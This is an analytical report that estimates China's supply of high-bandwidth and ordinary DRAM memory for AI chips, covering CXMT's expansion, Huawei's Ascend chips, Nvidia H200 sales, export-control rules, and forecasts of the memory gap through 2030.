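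HiBL 1.0 is probably not HBM in the usual sense. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows what appear to be memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM's dense wiring, and the memory's bandwidth is closer to LPDDR's. Epoch AI thinks CXMT may supply ordinary LPDDR or a custom product. A single supplier with a single customer has little reason to follow an industry standard.

HiZQ 2.0 seems to be real HBM. The 950DT comes in 96 GB and 144 GB versions with the same bandwidth, which fits stacks of eight and twelve dies. Huawei's documentation lists four stacks for the 950DT, so each one delivers about 1 terabyte per second. With the standard 1,024 data pins, each pin would need to run at 7.8 gigabits per second, which is faster than HBM3 but slower than the best HBM3E. CXMT's HBM3E reportedly performed more like HBM3 in tests, so it might not be fast enough. Huawei could be using foreign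 HBM3E, a Chinese stack with more pins, or better CXMT memory than the test reports suggest.

CXMT and XMC are the most likely Chinese suppliers of Huawei-branded memory, judging by what they can make. The brand name is not evidence that the memory comes from China. According to The Information, Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists that chip with 288 GB of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

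Huawei is also developing memory that departs further from the standard. It plans to present a stack with 4,096 data pins, twice as many as HBM4, at a chip conference in February 2027, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026). At about 2.4 gigabits per second per pin, the speed of HBM2, the stack would deliver 1,229 GB per second, nearly as much as the best HBM3E. However, it has only five layers of silicon, so it may not hold much data, and a conference paper does not show that a factory can make the design in volume.

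### Nvidia's H200

Chinese companies could also get foreign HBM by buying finished Nvidia chips, since the American ban does not cover HBM already mounted in a processor. Nvidia's H200 carries 141 GB of HBM3E. IFP estimated in March that an American rule from January could allow exports of up to a million H200s. That many would contain about six times as much HBM as Epoch AI thinks Huawei gets from Chinese makers in 2026.

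The Chinese government blocked most of these sales. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that no H200s had been sold to Chinese companies by mid-May. It suggests this was partly because Beijing wanted to develop China's own chips and expected Washington to change the rules again. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

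Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in its third quarter but had stopped shipping them by mid-November. At the reported price of $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. They would provide a tenth as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year and contain more than half as much HBM as Huawei is expected to get from Chinese producers. Even these brief sales were large compared with Chinese HBM production, so Beijing's refusal seems to hurt China in the short term.

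### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can avoid the memory shortage by renting foreign chips in other countries. Brookings cites reports that ByteDance and Alibaba have done this in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, but considers the scale marginal.

That may be a serious underestimate. The United States has since restricted such rentals. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the new rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. At $40,000 each, the lower figure would buy 1.1 million B300s. If only a fifth of those, or 220,000 chips, were for Chinese companies, they would match the peak arithmetic speed of about 1.5 million Ascend 950s. The forecast is for 2027, includes equipment other than chips and may count lost sales to other customers, so this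 is only a guide to the possible scale.

The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centres are. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule took effect on 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a delay of 90 days. Either way, the rule came too late to affect the computing power available to Chinese developers in 2026 very much. If it works, they will depend more on Huawei, and therefore on the supply of HBM.

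### Doing more with less bandwidth

Software can make up for some of the missing bandwidth. Storing each weight in half as many bits halves the data a chip reads per token, which doubles its maximum speed. Operators can also use larger batches, or spread the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across many chips so that each chip holds and reads only a few experts.

Huawei's large systems suit this last method. Its new SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. The messages between experts are small, so the modest speed of each link matters less. But distant chips share parts of the network, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge the whole system's performance.

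Better software could greatly increase chips' output. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per processor with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Such improvements let Chinese companies do more with their chips, but they don't necessarily narrow the gap, because Nvidia's customers can use them too. Huawei may have more room to improve because its software is less mature.

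### Effects on Chinese AI models

Brookings estimated in June 2026 that Chinese models lagged by several months, and it attributes the lag to a shortage of computing power caused by export controls. This is plausible, but a memory shortage is only part of the explanation. Chinese developers also have weaker processors and less mature software, and many have trained on Nvidia chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. If so, China's HBM supply had little direct effect on their training.

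DeepSeek is the most familiar example of a Chinese developer held back by its hardware. It tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. That failure is evidence against SemiAnalysis's 2025 argument that DeepSeek would already have released R2 and V4 if China had been able to make all the Ascends it wanted. DeepSeek had Ascends but could not make them work well enough, and more HBM would not have solved its software problems.

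DeepSeek later released V4, which Brookings describes as close to the frontier and optimised to run on Ascend. So a company can build a strong model despite the shortage. It is impossible to tell from the release alone whether V4 would have been better or come out sooner with more memory.

The shortage probably had more effect on how many people Chinese companies could serve. ByteDance, which already buys from Huawei and Cambricon, doubled its order from the smaller designer Iluvatar CoreX to 100,000 chips in 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources. Iluvatar also gave ByteDance chips it had meant to use itself. 观察者网 says the original order was mainly to run models for the growing number of people using ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. ByteDance would have had less reason to buy from Iluvatar if it had enough of the best Chinese chips.

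The low prices charged for using Chinese models seem to be evidence against a severe chip shortage, but they do not disprove one. Brookings reports that some estimates put them at about a sixth of American prices per token, which could reflect smaller models, lower profits or rented foreign hardware. Developers' records of which chips they used, how long users waited, and which training runs they postponed for lack of hardware would be better evidence. Chinese companies have good reasons not to publish those records, especially where the chips were smuggled or rented abroad.

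## How soon could the gap narrow?

If CXMT expands HBM production as analysts expect, foreign makers will produce about 16 times as much HBM as Chinese makers in 2028, down from about 110 times in 2026. The ratio in ordinary DRAM will change much less. In both markets, the absolute difference in output will probably grow, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are expanding from a far larger base.

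### HBM in 2028

Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM will fall from 73 times as much in 2026 to 11 times as much in 2028, counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei. The forecast depends mainly on how many wafers CXMT uses for HBM. Epoch AI takes those figures from Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who published them in June 2026. The last column below extends the earlier calculation for 2026, assuming the same steady rise in wafer starts and the same five-month lag.

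| Year | CXMT's HBM wafer starts per month, at year-end | Wafers that end up in AI chips during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 385,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 725,000 |

The number of wafers that reach AI chips rises eightfold between 2026 and 2028. As a rough guide to what else changes, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make just under 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028. Huawei's chip for that year, the Ascend 960, should be about as fast as an H100 and carry 288 GB of HBM, so Huawei would use about 280 million GB, twelve times as much as in 2026. If the gap were 11-fold, Nvidia would use about 3,100 million GB, or 1.8 times its 2026 total.

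| Change from 2026 to 2028 | Factor |
|---|---|
| More HBM wafers at CXMT | × 8.1 |
| Smaller share of Chinese HBM for Huawei | × 0.88 |
| Better yield and more memory per wafer | × 1.7 |
| Huawei's usable HBM | × 12 |
| Nvidia's usable HBM | × 1.8 |
| Reduction in the gap (12 ÷ 1.8) | 6.7 |

The factor of 1.7 is what remains after accounting for the other factors, so it includes any errors in them. A rise in CXMT's yield from 25% to 43% would by itself produce it. That improvement roughly cancels out Nvidia's growth, so the extra wafers account for almost all of the narrowing.

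The gap between the makers is wider than the gap between Nvidia and Huawei as buyers. Epoch AI assumes that in 2028 Nvidia will take 44% of the world's HBM, while Huawei will get 65% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's. If those shares are right, an 11-fold gap between the buyers means a 16-fold gap between the makers.

CXMT earns more from ordinary DRAM than from HBM, so Wang and colleagues assume in their forecast that the Chinese government will push it to put more wafers into HBM. If the expansion runs a year late, the 2028 gap between Nvidia and Huawei would be about 21-fold instead of 11-fold, even if yields improve on schedule. If CXMT expands on schedule and reaches SK Hynix's yield of about 70%, the gap would be about 7-fold.

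A delay looks more likely than an early narrowing, given the low yields that Popa reported in October 2026. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) reported in May that CXMT was moving about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, much more than SemiAnalysis's figures. CXMT's accounts fit the SemiAnalysis figures better, since almost all of its revenue comes from ordinary DRAM.

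The capacity figures also overstate how useful the narrowing would be. Epoch AI expects the gap in total memory bandwidth to fall only from 71-fold to 32-fold, because Nvidia will be using much faster HBM. Huawei plans to reach 14.4 terabytes per second with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI infers that Huawei expects its suppliers to have memory between HBM3E and HBM4 by then. Nvidia's Rubin, which uses HBM4, already has 22 terabytes per second.

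### HBM in 2030

In a scenario deliberately generous to China, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies will be starting 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, with 30% going to HBM. That is 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

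The memory gap would be smaller than the gap in computing power. Epoch AI assumes a Huawei chip with 384 GB of HBM and about four times the speed of an H100, so Huawei would use between 1.15 billion and 1.73 billion GB of HBM. The top of that range is about as much as Nvidia uses in 2026.

But Citrini Research expects world production of HBM to reach 37,500 million GB in 2030, more than ten times the 2026 total. Huawei's supply in the generous scenario would be 3% to 5% of that, about the same share as in 2028. If both forecasts are right, the ratio will hardly improve after 2028, even though China will be making far more HBM.

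### Two forecasts for ordinary DRAM

In its August 2026 forecast, Citrini also expects China to become the world's second-largest DRAM producer, after South Korea. In a July Counterpoint report, *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 35*, Hwang and Bai (2026) expect CXMT's market share to rise only from 9% to 11% by 2028. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because Citrini's ranks countries by production and Counterpoint's covers one company's market share.

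Citrini counts factories and estimates how many wafers each could start. Its total for Chinese companies, as reported by Tom's Hardware, is 1.41 million wafers a month in 2030, up from 400,000 at the end of 2026. CXMT accounts for 950,000 of the 2030 total, YMTC and XMC together for 200,000, and two smaller makers, Swaysure and JHICC, for 140,000 and 120,000 respectively. Counterpoint's figure is for one company, two years earlier, and its market shares are normally shares of revenue.

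A chipmaker's share of revenue can be well below its share of capacity. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have about 17% of the world's DRAM capacity at the end of 2027 but to ship only 12% of the bits that year, because of its new production lines and older nodes. CXMT's average price was also 5% to 10% below its rivals' in early 2026. At a price 8% lower, 12% of the bits would bring in about 11% of the revenue, which matches Counterpoint's figure for 2028.

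Wang and colleagues expect the price difference to widen because the leaders are selling more server memory and HBM. CXMT's share of bits sold could therefore grow faster than its share of revenue.

Nomura's forecast for CXMT shows a similar difference between capacity and output. According to 404kresearch's *CXMT Deep Dive*, the bank expects capacity to reach 550,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, but effective output to average about 400,000 a month over that year. The lower number allows for lines that open partway through the year, idle machines and defective chips.

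Citrini's figure of 950,000 wafers a month in 2030 is still hard to believe. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach 500,000 at the end of 2028 after adding 70,000 to 85,000 a year. To reach Citrini's figure two years later, it would have to add 225,000 a year. CXMT may have the space, since Wang and colleagues estimate that its Shanghai site alone could eventually have room for more than 400,000 wafers a month.

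Lithography machines are the bigger obstacle. Citrini assumes that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE will begin volume production of immersion DUV machines in late 2026 or early 2027 and that a competing Chinese machine will follow in 2028, after which lithography will no longer limit Chinese DRAM. Tom's Hardware notes that neither toolmaker has delivered a commercial immersion machine and doubts that their machines will produce much DRAM before the early 2030s. The later date seems more realistic, because a memory maker also needs time to learn to use a new machine. New export controls on foreign DUV machines would make Citrini's forecast even less likely.

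### What Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are building

The table lists the main projects in *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026), with Micron's Idaho spending from Kuo (2026), in *Weekly news roundup*.

| Company | Project | Start of production | Announced cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Conversion of flash lines to DRAM | 2026 | |
| Samsung | P5 | 2028 | |
| SK Hynix | M15X, South Korea | First half of 2026 | |
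| Micron | PSMC's P5 plant, Taiwan | 2027 | |
| Micron | Boise, Idaho | From 2027 | $50 billion |
| Micron | Expansion in Japan | Second half of 2028 | $10 billion |
| Micron | New York | 2030 | $100 billion |

CSIS reports that Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new South Korean factories in the coming years. The South Korean government has announced a national semiconductor project of more than 800 trillion won (about $600 billion), according to Huxiu's *韩国最高层押上800万亿韩元, 揭开存储繁荣背后的“窄化”风险* (2026). These totals probably overlap, and companies can cancel or postpone much of the spending. But even a fraction of it would far exceed the 29.5 billion yuan (about $4 billion) of projects in CXMT's prospectus, though CXMT can now invest its own profits as well.

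Wang and colleagues estimate how these plans affect DRAM capacity, including the capacity used for HBM. All figures are in thousands of wafers a month.

| Maker | End of 2026 | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720 | 50 | 110 | 880 |
| SK Hynix | 595 | 60 | 90 | 745 |
| Micron | 385 | 90 | 115 | 590 |
| The three together | 1,700 | 200 | 315 | 2,215 |
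| CXMT | 350 | 70 | 80 | 500 |

CXMT grows by 43% and the three leaders by 30%, so the ratio between them falls from 4.9 to 4.4. But the leaders add more wafers because they start from a much larger base, so the difference grows from 1.35 million wafers a month to 1.72 million.

Most of the improvement in the ratio comes early. CXMT accounts for 45% of the capacity that the four companies add in 2026, but only 26% in 2027 and 20% in 2028, when several of its rivals' new factories open. The ratio is about 4.5 at the end of 2027 and barely changes in 2028. CXMT almost catches up with Micron in 2026, but the gap between them then widens from 35,000 wafers a month to 90,000.

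The same thing happens on a larger scale in HBM, where Nvidia's lead over Huawei falls from 73-fold to 11-fold while the difference in usable HBM grows from about 1.7 billion GB to 2.8 billion GB. Nvidia's increase alone is five times Huawei's entire Chinese supply in 2028. The ratio better measures how quickly China's industry is catching up, but the difference matters more for how many additional AI chips each side can build.

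### 3D DRAM and memory bonded to the processor

CXMT could try to avoid its disadvantages by making a different kind of memory. *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) describes a July ZDNet Korea report that CXMT was turning to 3D DRAM and to custom memory stacked with processors. Hwang and Bai discuss two related technologies, vertical-channel transistors and wafer-on-wafer bonding, but leave open whether CXMT will adopt them.

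A vertical-channel transistor stands upright instead of lying along the silicon. In today's DRAM, each memory cell covers 6F², where F is roughly the size of the smallest feature the factory prints. An upright transistor can reduce that to 4F², which fits 50% more cells in the same area without finer printing. 3D DRAM would go further by stacking layers of cells, as flash makers do. Both designs rely less on advanced lithography but require more difficult etching and deposition. The leading makers are developing 4F² cells too, so these designs would not be unique to China.

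Bonding memory directly to the processor solves a different problem, the limited room for data connections along the processor's edges. Ordinary HBM sits beside the processor and sends data through those edges. Doubling a processor's width doubles the length of its edges but quadruples its area, so its capacity for arithmetic can outgrow the connections that supply it with data. Memory bonded above or below the processor can send data through the whole surface instead.

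With so much room for connections, each one can be slow. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, or 32,000 gigabits per second. At 1 gigabit per second each, that would take 32,000 data connections. Spaced 10 micrometres apart, they would fit in about 3 of the chip's roughly 800 square millimetres of logic. The DRAM circuits could run much slower than HBM4's, which could suit CXMT's older processes.

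Capacity is harder to match. At the density of SK Hynix's 1z DDR4, one layer of DRAM covering those 800 square millimetres would hold about 30 GB. Matching the 96 GB version of the 950DT would take four layers, and the 144 GB version five, before allowing for the space taken by vertical connections. CXMT would have to stack dies after all, this time on top of a processor that draws hundreds of watts. A failure late in assembly could also ruin an expensive logic die along with the memory.

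As with ordinary HBM, China can still buy most of the bonding equipment. But Epoch AI finds that American controls cover tools that fill the vertical connections with metal, which become more important as stacks grow taller. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type of hybrid bonder, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Those figures do not show how many machines went to memory makers.

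Sohail reports that Chinese companies have so far made sample 3D DRAM chips and begun projects with customers. But no published results show that the new memory can match HBM when running AI models, and none show what it would cost or what share of the chips would work in volume production.

Samsung and SK Hynix are researching the same ideas but are in no hurry to sell products based on them, because they make so much from standard products. That could give CXMT an opening, especially with Huawei as a customer willing to design chips around its memory, but the opening is unlikely to matter much before 2030. Huawei's published plans, which run through 2029, don't include an Ascend chip that uses its own technique for stacking logic dies, and Epoch AI describes memory stacked on logic as part of Huawei's longer-term plans.

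### If memory prices fall

High prices are paying for expansion by both Chinese and Korean producers. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) describes how CXMT's profits give it more money for HBM and LPDDR6, the next generation of phone memory. SemiAnalysis expects the shortage to worsen in 2027, with supply a low- to mid-teens percentage below demand, and perhaps to last through 2028. A sharp fall in prices before then would therefore probably come from weaker demand, such as a cut in AI spending.

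The Bank of Korea modelled what would happen if AI investment slowed, financing became harder and Chinese supply grew at the same time. Memory prices would be 15% below its main forecast in 2027 and 51% below in 2028 (Hong, 2026, *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"*). The memory analyst Jim Handy is more pessimistic, saying prices could eventually return to 2024 levels (Lee, 2026, *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*).

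If prices fell by 51% from their level in the third quarter of 2026 and CXMT's costs stayed the same, its gross margin would fall from almost 90% to 79%. At 2024 prices, its margin was slightly negative. Its costs have fallen since then but are still higher than its rivals', so if prices kept falling, CXMT would start losing money before they did.

CXMT might nevertheless keep investing for longer than Samsung and SK Hynix. Its state backers stayed with it while it built up losses of 36.65 billion yuan, equal to about two-thirds of its net profit in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung and SK Hynix have far more money, but they have to justify new factories to shareholders made nervous by a fall of about a third in the companies' share prices in the three months to 20 November. Any downturn would also hurt South Korea, since the two companies produced about 81% of the increase in listed companies'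 operating profit in the first nine months of 2026, according to *韩国AI相关出口额3年激增约305%，韩国央行为何“泼冷水”* (Pan, 2026).

A moderate fall in prices could narrow the gap in ordinary DRAM if the Korean companies and Micron postponed factories planned for 2028 while CXMT kept building. Long-term contracts would limit this effect by protecting part of the leaders' revenue. A collapse to 2024 prices would be more dangerous for CXMT, which would again depend on the state to pay for its expansion.

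Cheaper ordinary DRAM would also give CXMT more reason to make HBM. CXMT gets less than a third as many bits from a wafer of HBM as from a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so it has to charge more than three times as much per bit to earn the same revenue per wafer. At the third-quarter average of $1.90 per gigabit for DRAM, that means at least $1,100 for a 24 GB stack, before the extra cost of stacking. If ordinary DRAM prices halved, the figure would fall to about $550. Chinese HBM prices might fall less, because export controls keep most foreign HBM out of the country. CXMT could then move wafers to HBM with less government pressure, if Chinese companies were still buying AI chips.
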